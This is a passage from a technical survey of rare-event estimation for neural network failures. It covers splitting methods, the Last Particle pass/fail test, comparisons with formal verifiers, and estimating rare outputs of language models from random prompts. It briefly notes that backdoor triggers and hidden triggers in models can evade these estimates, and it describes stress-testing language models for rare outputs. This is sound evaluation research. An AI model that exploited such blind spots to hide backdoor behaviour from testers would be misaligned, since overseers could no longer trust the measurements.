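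The sectors help only if they separate the two failing regions. The last column shows results for two sectors with a well-placed boundary. When the boundary instead left the larger region in the same sector as half of the smaller one, the typical error with 500 particles rose back to a factor of 76. A tester seldom knows where to put such a boundary in the 784-dimensional space of digit images.

### Other counterexamples and replies

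In another of Breitung's examples, one input has an unusually heavy tail. The score rises slowly at first along that input's axis and then much faster, so the nearest failing point is there. The particles moved along the other axis instead, because the score initially rose faster on it. Breitung regards subset simulation as a form of extrapolation, since the score's behavior near the origin determines where the method searches for failures.

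Breitung also objects that the result depends on how the tester writes the score. For example, multiplying s₁ by ten leaves the set of failing inputs unchanged but changes which particles survive. The most probable failing point, which FORM uses, doesn't depend on such choices. *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, by Yang, Cao and colleagues, examines this problem for linear, exponential and scaled scores and proposes an improvement. Its coauthors include Siu-Kui Au, who introduced subset simulation with James Beck.

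Other replies change the algorithm. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose a branching version for problems where ordinary moves fail to explore the whole space. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) applies a different method to Breitung's two-region example. Most runs of that method also underestimated p at first, but the median run met its stopping rule after only 400 score evaluations.

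These replies show that the two-region example is solvable, but they don't give a general guarantee. Breitung's examples are artificial and two-dimensional, so they don't show how often the same problem occurs with real networks. But when a network can output many wrong labels, a run has many opportunities to follow the wrong one.

### Checking a run

Comparing splitting with plain Monte Carlo where failures are common, as in the earlier experiments, can expose a programming mistake. Even if the two estimates agree there, the splitting run may miss failure regions under weaker noise.

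Plain samples can also check the early levels of the run. In the two-region example, 100,000 plain samples would include about 100 above the third level, with about seven on the "1" side. A run that had lost that side would have no samples there, but its estimated probability of reaching the level would be only about 7% too low, so comparing probabilities alone could easily miss the problem. For a classifier, the tester can compare which wrong labels have the highest logit among the plain samples and among the run's samples. This check can't detect a region that becomes distinct only at levels too rare for plain sampling to reach.

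Repeating the whole run with new random numbers measures how much the estimates vary, including the effect of correlated copies. However, every run can miss the same failure region. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a region, twenty runs will all miss it about 12% of the time, and if the chance is 0.1%, they will all miss it 98% of the time. One estimate far above the others may be the only sign of such a region, so the tester shouldn't discard it as an outlier. The tester should report the average of all the runs rather than the median, because the unbiasedness results apply only to the average.

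Acceptance rates can show that particles are stuck, and Webb and colleagues include an option to adjust the moves according to these rates. But particles with a healthy acceptance rate may be taking tiny steps or staying within one region. Tit and colleagues describe a more informative rule, which keeps moving the particles until they have little correlation with their starting positions, although their experiments used a fixed number of moves. Even if doubling the number of moves doesn't change the estimate, the particles may be missing a failure region across a gap that they are unlikely to cross with either number of moves.

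The program can also record how many of the original particles have descendants at the end. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues show a run in which all 20 final particles came from two ancestors. Some loss is normal. Even with perfect moves and ρ = 0.1, only about 27 of 1,000 original particles would have descendants among the survivors of the sixth level. A final count of one or two suggests that the result depends on a few lucky draws. Even a high count doesn't rule out a missed region, because the descendants may all be in the same failure region.

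A second score can find a region that the first one missed. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues recommend trying several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. In their hardest test of the two-channel problem, three scores still disagreed after six million runs each. In a dissertation on subset simulation, Blandfort similarly suggests altering the shape of the score and checking whether the result holds.

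For a classifier, splitting can be run separately for each wrong label, using the single-label score described earlier. The classifier gives each failing input exactly one wrong label, so the probabilities for the separate labels should add up to p. If they add up to much more than the original estimate, the original run probably missed some failures. In the two-region example, using s₁ and s₂ separately removes the competition between them. This method takes nine runs for digits but 999 for a classifier with 1,000 labels, and it doesn't help if a run misses one of two regions with the same label.

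The tester can also plant a failure of known probability. For example, the tester can choose a random direction and count an input as a failure if it lies more than 4.75 standard deviations along that direction, which has probability 10⁻⁶ under Gaussian noise. The new score is the larger of the network's score and one that rises toward the planted region. If the original estimate was 10⁻⁹, the new one should be about 10⁻⁶. If it stays near 10⁻⁹, the run can miss a region a thousand times more probable than the one it found. The tester can make the test harder by making the planted score nearly flat at first, like s₁. Passing the test shows only that the run can find regions toward which the score rises in a similar way.

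Even if all these checks agree, every run may have missed the same failure region. For example, if the score doesn't change until a complete backdoor trigger is present, extra runs and extra moves will probably give the same estimate, and all of them will miss the backdoor.

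## Turning the estimate into a pass or fail verdict

Someone deciding whether to release a network needs a verdict as well as an estimate of p. Passing the network whenever the estimate is below a critical probability, p_c, doesn't limit how often a bad network passes, because a splitting estimate can fall far below the true p. In 2021, Tit and colleagues proposed a test that does limit this, at least in the ideal case.

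### The Last Particle test

The tester chooses p_c and an error rate α, for example 1%. The program then runs Last Particle, which replaces the lowest-scoring particle at each step. If every particle becomes a failing input, the network fails the test. If the lowest score is still below the failure level after m replacements, the network passes. The tester sets m so that a network with p = p_c would pass with probability at most α. Networks with a higher p pass even less often.

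To find m, we need to know how fast the levels rise. Let Lₖ be the level at the kth replacement, and let

Λₖ = −ln P(S > Lₖ),

where S is the score of a random input. Λ increases with the level and equals −ln p at the failure threshold.

Suppose the score varies continuously. If we draw one input at random, the chance that a second input will score higher is a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number is exponentially distributed with mean 1. Λ₁ is the lowest of N of these values, so it is exponential with mean 1/N. The program then replaces the lowest particle with a fresh draw from above L₁, so all N particles are again independent draws from above the current level. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the next increase in Λ is also exponential with mean 1/N.

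Λₘ is therefore the sum of m independent exponential variables, which has a gamma distribution with shape m and rate N. Its mean is m/N and its standard deviation is √m/N. The network passes if Λₘ is still below −ln p, so

P(pass) = 1/(m − 1)! × ∫ t^(m−1) e^(−t) dt, from t = 0 to N ln(1/p).

(The paper prints t^m in this integral, which would be right for shape m + 1. Its published values of m agree with t^(m−1).)

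With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01, a network with p = p_c has its failure threshold at Λ = 23.03. After 64 replacements, Λ has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4, and the chance that it is below 23.03 is 0.7%. After 63 replacements the chance is just over 1%, so m is 64. With 40 moves per replacement, the test takes about 2,560 network calls. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ samples with no failures to support the same verdict, which would take 53 days at 10,000 images a second.

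Stricter limits require little additional computation. Lowering p_c to 10⁻³⁰ raises m to 167, and lowering α to 0.001 at the original p_c raises m to 69.

The table shows how often an ideal run passes networks with different values of p, for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01.

| True p | Passes with N = 2, m = 64 | Passes with N = 20, m = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003% | practically never |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% | 1% |
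| 10⁻¹¹ | 4% | 41% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13% | 96% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 75% | practically always |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.9% | practically always |

With two particles, the test fails most networks whose p is only slightly below the limit. Tit and colleagues don't regard this as a serious fault, because those networks have failing inputs. A manufacturer whose network has p = 10⁻¹² might consider it serious, and can make the test more accurate by using 20 particles, which takes eight times the computation.

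The verdict depends on the number of replacements rather than the estimate of p. With two particles, the estimate halves at each replacement, so it falls below the limit p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ after 34 replacements. A tester who compared the estimate directly with p_c would pass a network with p = 10⁻⁸, a hundred times the limit, about 70% of the time.

A network with no failing inputs always passes. But the published algorithm checks only the lowest score, so it can also pass a network when one of its two particles is a failing input. A program should report any failing input it finds, even if the verdict is a pass.

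### When the error rate holds

The gamma distribution applies only if each replacement is a fresh, independent draw from above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the real distribution approaches it exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, if the moves can reach every part of the input space with some minimum probability. The theorem doesn't establish that 40 moves are enough for a particular network.

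Too few moves can produce wrong passes. With no moves, the program would copy the better of two particles over the worse one, giving both the same score. The level would never rise again, the program would use up its 64 replacements, and the network would pass. Every network would pass this way unless one of the first two random inputs happened to fail. A run that is stuck for any other reason ends the same way, so its result looks the same as a robust network's.

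Using only two particles makes this more likely. The program always copies the one remaining particle, so after the first replacement the whole run descends from a single random input. If that particle enters a region it can't leave, the run has no others elsewhere.

The error rate also applies to only one run on one network. If a network has a 1% chance of passing and its developer can rerun the test until it passes, 70 runs give it about a 50% chance of passing at least once. The share of passed networks that are bad can also differ from α. If a company tests 1,000 bad networks that each have a 1% chance of passing, and ten good networks that are certain to pass, about half of the networks that pass will be bad.

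A pass therefore means only that, if p were p_c or higher, the run would have passed with probability at most α, assuming the moves produced fresh independent particles.

### Comparing the verdicts with proofs

On small networks, testers can compare these verdicts with those of a formal verifier, a program that tries either to find a failing input or to prove that none exists. Many verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's outputs from bounds on its inputs. If the upper bound on the final score is below zero, no input in the region can fail.

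The bounds are often too loose. Suppose the score is a − b − 1, where neurons a and b both equal an input x between 0 and 1.5. The true score is always −1, but a verifier that bounds a and b separately gets an upper bound of 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, so it can't rule out a failure. If it splits the range at 0.75 and bounds each half separately, the upper bound is −0.25 in both halves, which completes the proof. This strategy, called branch and bound, can settle the question given enough time, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier runs faster but leaves some questions open, because it doesn't split the range enough to guarantee an answer.

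In the collision-detection experiment by Webb and colleagues, splitting agreed with formal verification on all 500 rules. This is good evidence that splitting can find very rare failures, but the network was very small, and the runs used far more particles and moves than the Last Particle example above.

Webb and colleagues also compared splitting with an incomplete method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which encloses all possible outputs in a convex region and certifies an image if the worst point of that region is correct. They applied both methods to 50 test images at several stages of the robustness training described earlier. The share of images with no failing input is at least the share that Wong and Kolter's method certifies. It is at most the share for which splitting finds no failure, because splitting never reports a failure that doesn't exist.

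Neither method shows how far its limit is from the true value. Webb and colleagues point out that lowering P_min, the probability at which a run stops, can tighten their limit, but only if the particles can reach the failing regions. Memory also constrained the convex method. Even for this small network, it couldn't certify images against noise of 0.2 or 0.3 at any stage of robustness training, or against noise of 0.1 during the first 31 passes.

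### Nine disputed passes on aircraft networks

Tit and colleagues ran their test on five rules for each of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, 225 cases in total. They used two particles, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰. For comparison, they ran ERAN, a verification toolkit, in a complete mode with a limit of 600 seconds per case.

| | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier rejected the network | Verifier gave no answer |
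|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle passed | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Last Particle failed | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The test agreed with every proof, as it must if both programs are correct. It also found failing inputs in four cases that the verifier had left undecided, and it was faster on every rule except the fourth. Worryingly, it gave nine passes to networks that the verifier rejected. The verdicts were the same in ten repeated runs.

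Tit and colleagues explain the nine passes by saying that p_c was not low enough. If so, failing inputs exist but fill less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region that the rule covers. Tit and colleagues don't discuss how small such a region would be, and simple geometry makes their explanation doubtful. If all five of a network's inputs vary and the failing region is a cube, its width in each direction is the fifth root of 10⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range. If a rule fixes one input, the width is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the range. A long, thin region could be wider in some directions, but it would have to be even narrower in others.

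The regions would probably have to be smaller than this, because a two-particle test rarely passes a network whose p is just below p_c. If α was 0.01, a network would need a p of about 10⁻⁶³ or less to have a 50% chance of passing all ten runs. The corresponding cube's width is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the range.

32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.3 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If an input varies over a range of width 1, a cube of width 10⁻¹⁰ will usually fall between neighboring numbers and contain no input that the network could receive in that format. Nine such regions would be surprising, given that the same test found failures in the other 103 rejected cases.

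Stuck runs would also explain the result. If the score leads the particles away from the failing region, two particles with 40 moves per replacement could easily miss it in all ten runs, even if p is far above 10⁻⁵⁰.

The failing region may also have no volume at all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built this way. Each encodes a logical formula, and an input counts as a failure only if it satisfies the formula and all its values are exactly 0 or 1. The failing inputs are isolated points, so p is zero although failures exist. Something similar could happen with ACAS Xu if two of a network's outputs can tie but never cross and the verifier counts a tie as a violation, in which case no value of p_c would be low enough to detect the violation.

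The verifier may also have been wrong. Ladner and colleagues warn that allowing a small numerical tolerance in the constraints can make a rule that holds appear to fail. In five of the 225 cases, ERAN's optimizer returned the status "infeasible" instead of a usable answer, which may indicate numerical problems.

A tester who has the verifier's failing inputs could run the network on each one. If the output doesn't break the rule, the verifier made a mistake. If it does, the tester can draw random inputs from a small box around that point. Suppose the box covers a thousandth of the range in each of five directions, so that it makes up 10⁻¹⁵ of the region. If 1% of the samples in the box fail, then p is at least about 10⁻¹⁷, and the splitting run missed failures whose total probability is 33 orders of magnitude larger than p_c. If none fail, the tester can try a smaller box.

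### Digits and photographs

On handwritten digits, Tit and colleagues compared their test with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that bounds each neuron with linear functions. They used four networks, uniform L∞ noise, two particles, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻³⁵.

| Noise ε | DeepPoly certified | Last Particle passed | DeepPoly time | Last Particle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.04 s |
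| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.03 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 0.96 s |

As in the comparison with Wong and Kolter's method, the true share of images with no failing input lies between the two percentages. The gap between them is the share of images for which neither method settles whether a failing input exists, and it grows from 17 points at ε = 0.015 to 63 points at ε = 0.1. DeepPoly takes longer as the noise grows because the region is harder to bound, while Last Particle gets slightly faster because it finds more failures early.

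In 784 dimensions, a limit of p_c = 10⁻³⁵ still allows a failing region that spans most of the noise range in every pixel. A cube 85% as wide as that range in each dimension fills only about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the volume, so a network with a failing region of that size would almost always pass. For an aircraft network, the same kind of limit corresponds to a microscopic cube.

The largest tests used two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet50, on 100 correctly classified images each, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and only 20 moves per replacement. At ε = 0.02, MobileNet passed on 71% of images and ResNet50 on 81%. At ε = 0.06, the pass rates were 50% and 59%. On average, an image took about 1,000 to 1,500 network calls and at most 34 seconds.

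These runs show that the test is fast on large networks, but there was no verifier's answer to compare them with. They may also have used too few moves. Webb and colleagues used far more for much smaller images, though with a different kind of random move. In the later tests on digits, using few random-walk moves led to underestimates of p, which bias the test towards passing networks.

The average number of calls also suggests that most of the failing verdicts were easy. If α was 0.01, a pass takes about 1,800 calls, so the images that failed for MobileNet at ε = 0.02 must have averaged about 380 calls, or 19 replacements. With two particles, that count is typical of a failure probability near 10⁻⁴, which plain Monte Carlo can measure. The test may have separated images with fairly common failures from images where it found none, with few cases in between.

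### A verdict from independent samples

A tester who doesn't trust the Markov chain moves can use independent samples instead, but only to check much higher limits on p. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, PROVERO, that does this. Its inputs are a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. It returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is at most θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is above θ + η. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

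The simple way to meet this guarantee is to estimate p to within η/2, which takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples by the bound they use. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 55 million. PROVERO saves samples by asking easier questions first. Each step chooses two thresholds, θ₁ < θ₂, and draws

(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples, enough to tell whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂. The program starts with widely separated thresholds, which need few samples, and halves the gap if it can't decide. It divides δ among the steps so that the total error rate stays within the limit. If θ is 0.1 and the true p is 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples instead of 55 million.

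When p is very small, the saving is limited. By the same formula, telling p = 0 from p = θ takes at least 2 ln(1/δ)/θ samples. That is about 9,000 samples for θ = 10⁻³ and about 9 × 10¹⁰ for θ = 10⁻¹⁰. Baluta and colleagues used thresholds between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in their experiments. Because of the tolerance η, a "yes" with θ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 10⁻³ is evidence only that p is below 1.1 × 10⁻³.

The method is practical within that range. Baluta and colleagues ran it on 33 networks for handwritten digits and five for ImageNet photographs. It returned a definite answer for more than 95% of the digit cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet ones. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digit networks, a fast incomplete version of ERAN returned no answer for more than half of the inputs once the noise exceeded 0.05.

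They also looked for the largest noise radius at which PROVERO would still confirm a failure probability below about 10⁻³. Across images, this radius correlated with the size of the smallest change that a standard attack needed to fool the network, with an average correlation of about 0.85 for each of two attacks. The correlation varied between networks and fell to 0.39 in one case. The radius can therefore help show which images are harder to attack, but an attacker may still fool the network with a change smaller than that radius.

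Baluta and colleagues criticize the splitting method of Webb and colleagues for offering no guarantee at a confidence level the user chooses. Tit and colleagues reply that plain sampling can't reach low values of p_c. Both criticisms are fair. The Last Particle guarantee covers far rarer failures than PROVERO's, but it holds only if the particles move well enough, whereas PROVERO's weaker guarantee holds for any network.

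### A verdict on a whole population of inputs

All these tests judge one region at a time. Li and colleagues turn many local estimates into one global verdict. The tester chooses a local limit t and an acceptable share of exceptions. The network passes if no more than that share of inputs have a local failure probability above t. If the tester allows 10% of inputs to be exceptions, their handwritten-character classifier passes at t = 10⁻⁵, where about 5% of characters exceed the limit, but fails at t = 10⁻¹⁰, where about 14% do.

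The prediction for characters without a splitting run assumes that the score under noise is roughly normally distributed. If 200 noisy copies have an average score of −8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, failure is 5.3 standard deviations away and the predicted p is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The fitted line then corrects these predictions to match the splitting runs.

The combination takes far less computation than splitting alone. In about two hours, the combination covered 800 characters, compared with 70 for splitting alone and 25 for plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo also could not produce estimates for limits of 10⁻¹⁰ or below. Over 30 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimated share at t = 10⁻¹⁰ fell from 3.5 points with splitting alone to 0.9 with the combination.

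Li and colleagues present this as a form of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which the verdict is close to the truth with high probability. That guarantee covers the random choice of characters. If every local estimate is right, a standard bound shows that 800 characters are enough to put the share within about 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. But their splitting runs used 200 particles and only 10 moves per level. If those runs tend to underestimate p, the fitted line will reproduce the error for all 800 characters, and repeating the experiment won't reveal it.

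### How far verifiers reach now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, when Webb and colleagues argued that formal verification couldn't scale to networks with hundreds of inputs. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a failing input in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A deliberately simple entry, which tried an attack and then calculated bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

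The field is also growing. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The ACAS Xu benchmark now allows 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first verified these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

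The 94% depends on the choice of problems. The largest network in the contest, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the noise was only 1/255 of the pixel range. Some problems are still hard even with small photographs and networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 such problems, and on 14% of those for one network.

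A verifier's answer can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype with a bug in its output. Some entrants also rely on statistical evidence to report that a property holds. SobolBox, for example, samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers would eventually like every proof to be checkable by another program.

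For a network of moderate size, it makes sense to try an attack and a verifier first. If the verifier proves that no failing input exists, p is zero and splitting is unnecessary. Splitting is useful when the verifier runs out of time, or when failing inputs exist and the tester needs to know how common they are.

The contest still does not extend to large language models. In its sentence-classification benchmark, the network being verified has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 inputs from a language model's encoding of the sentence. The proofs cover only this small network, not the language model.

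## Language models: failures over random prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this section's tests, the failure probability p is the probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn prompt. The tester draws a prompt, the model responds, and the tester applies a fixed rule to decide whether the response is a failure. In most of these tests, the model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the prompt alone determines the response.

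Pixel noise has no equivalent in text. A tester can make a pixel 1% brighter, but the smallest change to a prompt is one token, and changing "now" to "not" can reverse the prompt's meaning. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, but a point between two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any token.

Splitting can still work on prompts directly. If the tokens are independent, the program can move by picking one position and redrawing its token from the distribution for that position. This move already preserves the input distribution, so the program only has to check that the new prompt still scores above the current level. But a single new token can change the score a lot, so the program can't make its steps arbitrarily small.

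### Choosing a distribution over prompts

Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that users send, whereas "uniform noise around one image" fully defines an input distribution. A company can sample prompts from its logs, but a splitting run has to create new prompts, and the acceptance rule uses the probability of each new prompt relative to the old one, which the logs don't contain.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests using another language model to generate the prompts. The acceptance rule would work because the generator can calculate the probability of any prompt, one token at a time. But p would then be the probability of failure on the generator's prompts, which may differ from real users' prompts in the unusual cases that cause failures.

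Common failures can be measured with realistic prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point to OpenAI's simulations of deployment-like conversations, which estimate how often a model misbehaves, but less precisely when the behavior is rare. The methods below use artificial prompt distributions to measure rarer failures.

### A benchmark with known answers

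Wu and Hilton built a benchmark from three small language models with one, two and four layers. A model "fails" when its most likely next token is a particular target token from its vocabulary of 48,262. The targets are harmless and stand in for rare bad outputs.

The prompts come from eight distributions, each with 21 to 34 tokens drawn independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words at their usual frequencies but in no sensible order, and a third produces fragments of Python code that end in a colon. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for most of these targets to appear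 even once in plain Monte Carlo sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit, makes those tokens more likely at each position, and reweights the results. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole prompts by exp(target logit/T), where T is a constant the tester tunes. It explores them with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to choose a promising replacement.

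The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers that a network passes between its layers. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the logit margin and calculates the probability that the margin is above zero. For each of 65,536 prompts, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the last 512 activations, which determine the output token, and splits them into a component that points toward the target's region and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder to make 2³² artificial sets of activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

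QLD needs only about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p if the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the outcome, but it has no advantage if the outcome depends on one part alone. The construction ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent. With far more samples, QLD improved only up to a point and remained worse than importance sampling, so Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits it.

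They scored each estimate q with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

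MHIS does best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11. Giving the same estimate for every target is equivalent to underestimating by a factor of 5.3 or overestimating by a factor of 36.

These scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Importance sampling often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate x through a fitted formula, axᶜ + b, before scoring it. They chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of other targets. A tester with a new model wouldn't have those probabilities, so the zero estimates would stay zero.

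Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failing prompts, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. No practical search can find a prompt that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Splitting over prompts would also fail, because a prompt whose hash nearly matches the target is no closer than any other prompt to one whose hash matches exactly. Their interest is partly because a model with a hidden trigger could pose a similar problem.

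### Splitting on activations

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), the method from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searches over activations instead of prompts. Each particle is a set of 512 activations from the end of the network, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, and it can be calculated exactly from the activations.

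The distribution of the activations is unknown, so the program fits one. It runs the model on 65,536 random prompts, records the activations, and transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It then models each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a normal one but has much heavier tails. A value above 5 has a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a standard normal variable.

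The splitting run uses 2,000 particles. At each level, it keeps the top 40% and makes 900 Langevin moves per particle. The gradient in these moves comes from the fitted distribution, not the score, so the moves keep the activations typical while the selection at each level shifts them toward the target. At p = 10⁻⁶, a run takes about 15 levels and 27 million score calculations. Each calculation runs only the last step of the network, but GA-AMLS still takes three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

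The same work introduces a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to q,

where ε is a tiny constant and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, an error by a factor of 1,000 in either direction costs about 59. At α = 2, which is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε, underestimating by a factor of 1,000 costs about 990 and overestimating by the same factor costs about 6.

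| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling goes from best in Wu and Hilton's comparison to worst here, mainly because the zeros now count as zeros.

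At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer model. The tie is due to a single prompt distribution, the hexadecimal strings, without which GA-AMLS would have an average loss of 19 and QLD 52. Even the best result, a loss of 17, is far from precise. A method would get that loss if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110, although a few very bad estimates could produce the same average.

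At α = 2 the ranking reverses. QLD tends to overestimate, which the loss now penalizes only lightly, while GA-AMLS has a smaller bias but sometimes gives an estimate thousands of times too low. A safety tester might therefore prefer QLD. But QLD doesn't always overestimate, and its loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model must reflect some severe underestimates.

The reference values add some uncertainty to the comparison. A target with p = 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Without the targets that appear fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer beats QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage is largest for rare targets, and QLD does better on the two-layer and four-layer models among targets with p above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

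The worst underestimates seem to come from the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low depended heavily on the tails:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
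| Normal | 92% |

With 5 degrees of freedom, a version that let several coordinates be extreme together reduced the 8% to zero. That is only one target out of 12, but it fits the explanation. The choice made little difference for the other two prompt distributions in this test. A tester with a new model wouldn't know which case applied, because 65,536 prompts contain little information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

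Repeating the run doesn't reveal this error, because the sampler accurately estimates the probability under the wrong distribution. Across five runs on the same target, the estimates typically varied by no more than about 25%, while the errors ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the target. The moves also seem to have worked well, since the scores became uncorrelated within tens of steps.

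Unlike a failing image, a failing set of activations may not correspond to any input, so it doesn't prove that the model can fail.

### Splitting on whole responses

Eshra and colleagues developed RARETRAP, which needs only the model's responses, so it works on models available only through an online service. As in the approach described earlier for images, each particle is a vector of standard normal numbers that a fixed function turns into an input.

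Here the vector z has 200 numbers and the function produces 40 tokens. It uses the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate, which is often much smaller than the model being tested. For position i in the prompt, the function calculates

eᵢ = μ + C^(1/2) Q Rᵢ z,

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to eᵢ. In this formula, μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, Q carries the 200 numbers into the embedding space, and Rᵢ is a random rotation that differs for each position. The program draws Q and the rotations once and then keeps them fixed. The resulting prompts are essentially strings of unrelated tokens.

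Eshra and colleagues tested two kinds of failure that waste computation. One is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and the other is an extremely repetitive response, with a repetition score of at least 0.99, where 0 means that no sequence of two to four tokens occurs twice. The splitting score is the response's length or its repetition score, so responses get longer or more repetitive with each level. In one run on OLMo-3-7B, the median response grew from 69 tokens in the initial sample to 651 at the next level and 4,159 at the one after.

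Each run starts with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, the program reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 prompts and starts splitting, with 900 new responses per level. The table shows the results for responses of at least 20,000 tokens. The first two columns of numbers use Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model.

| Model | Estimate of p | Responses used | Estimate with another surrogate |
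|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 200 | 0.995 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 200 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.090 | 1,900 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 1,900 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,900 | 0.31 |
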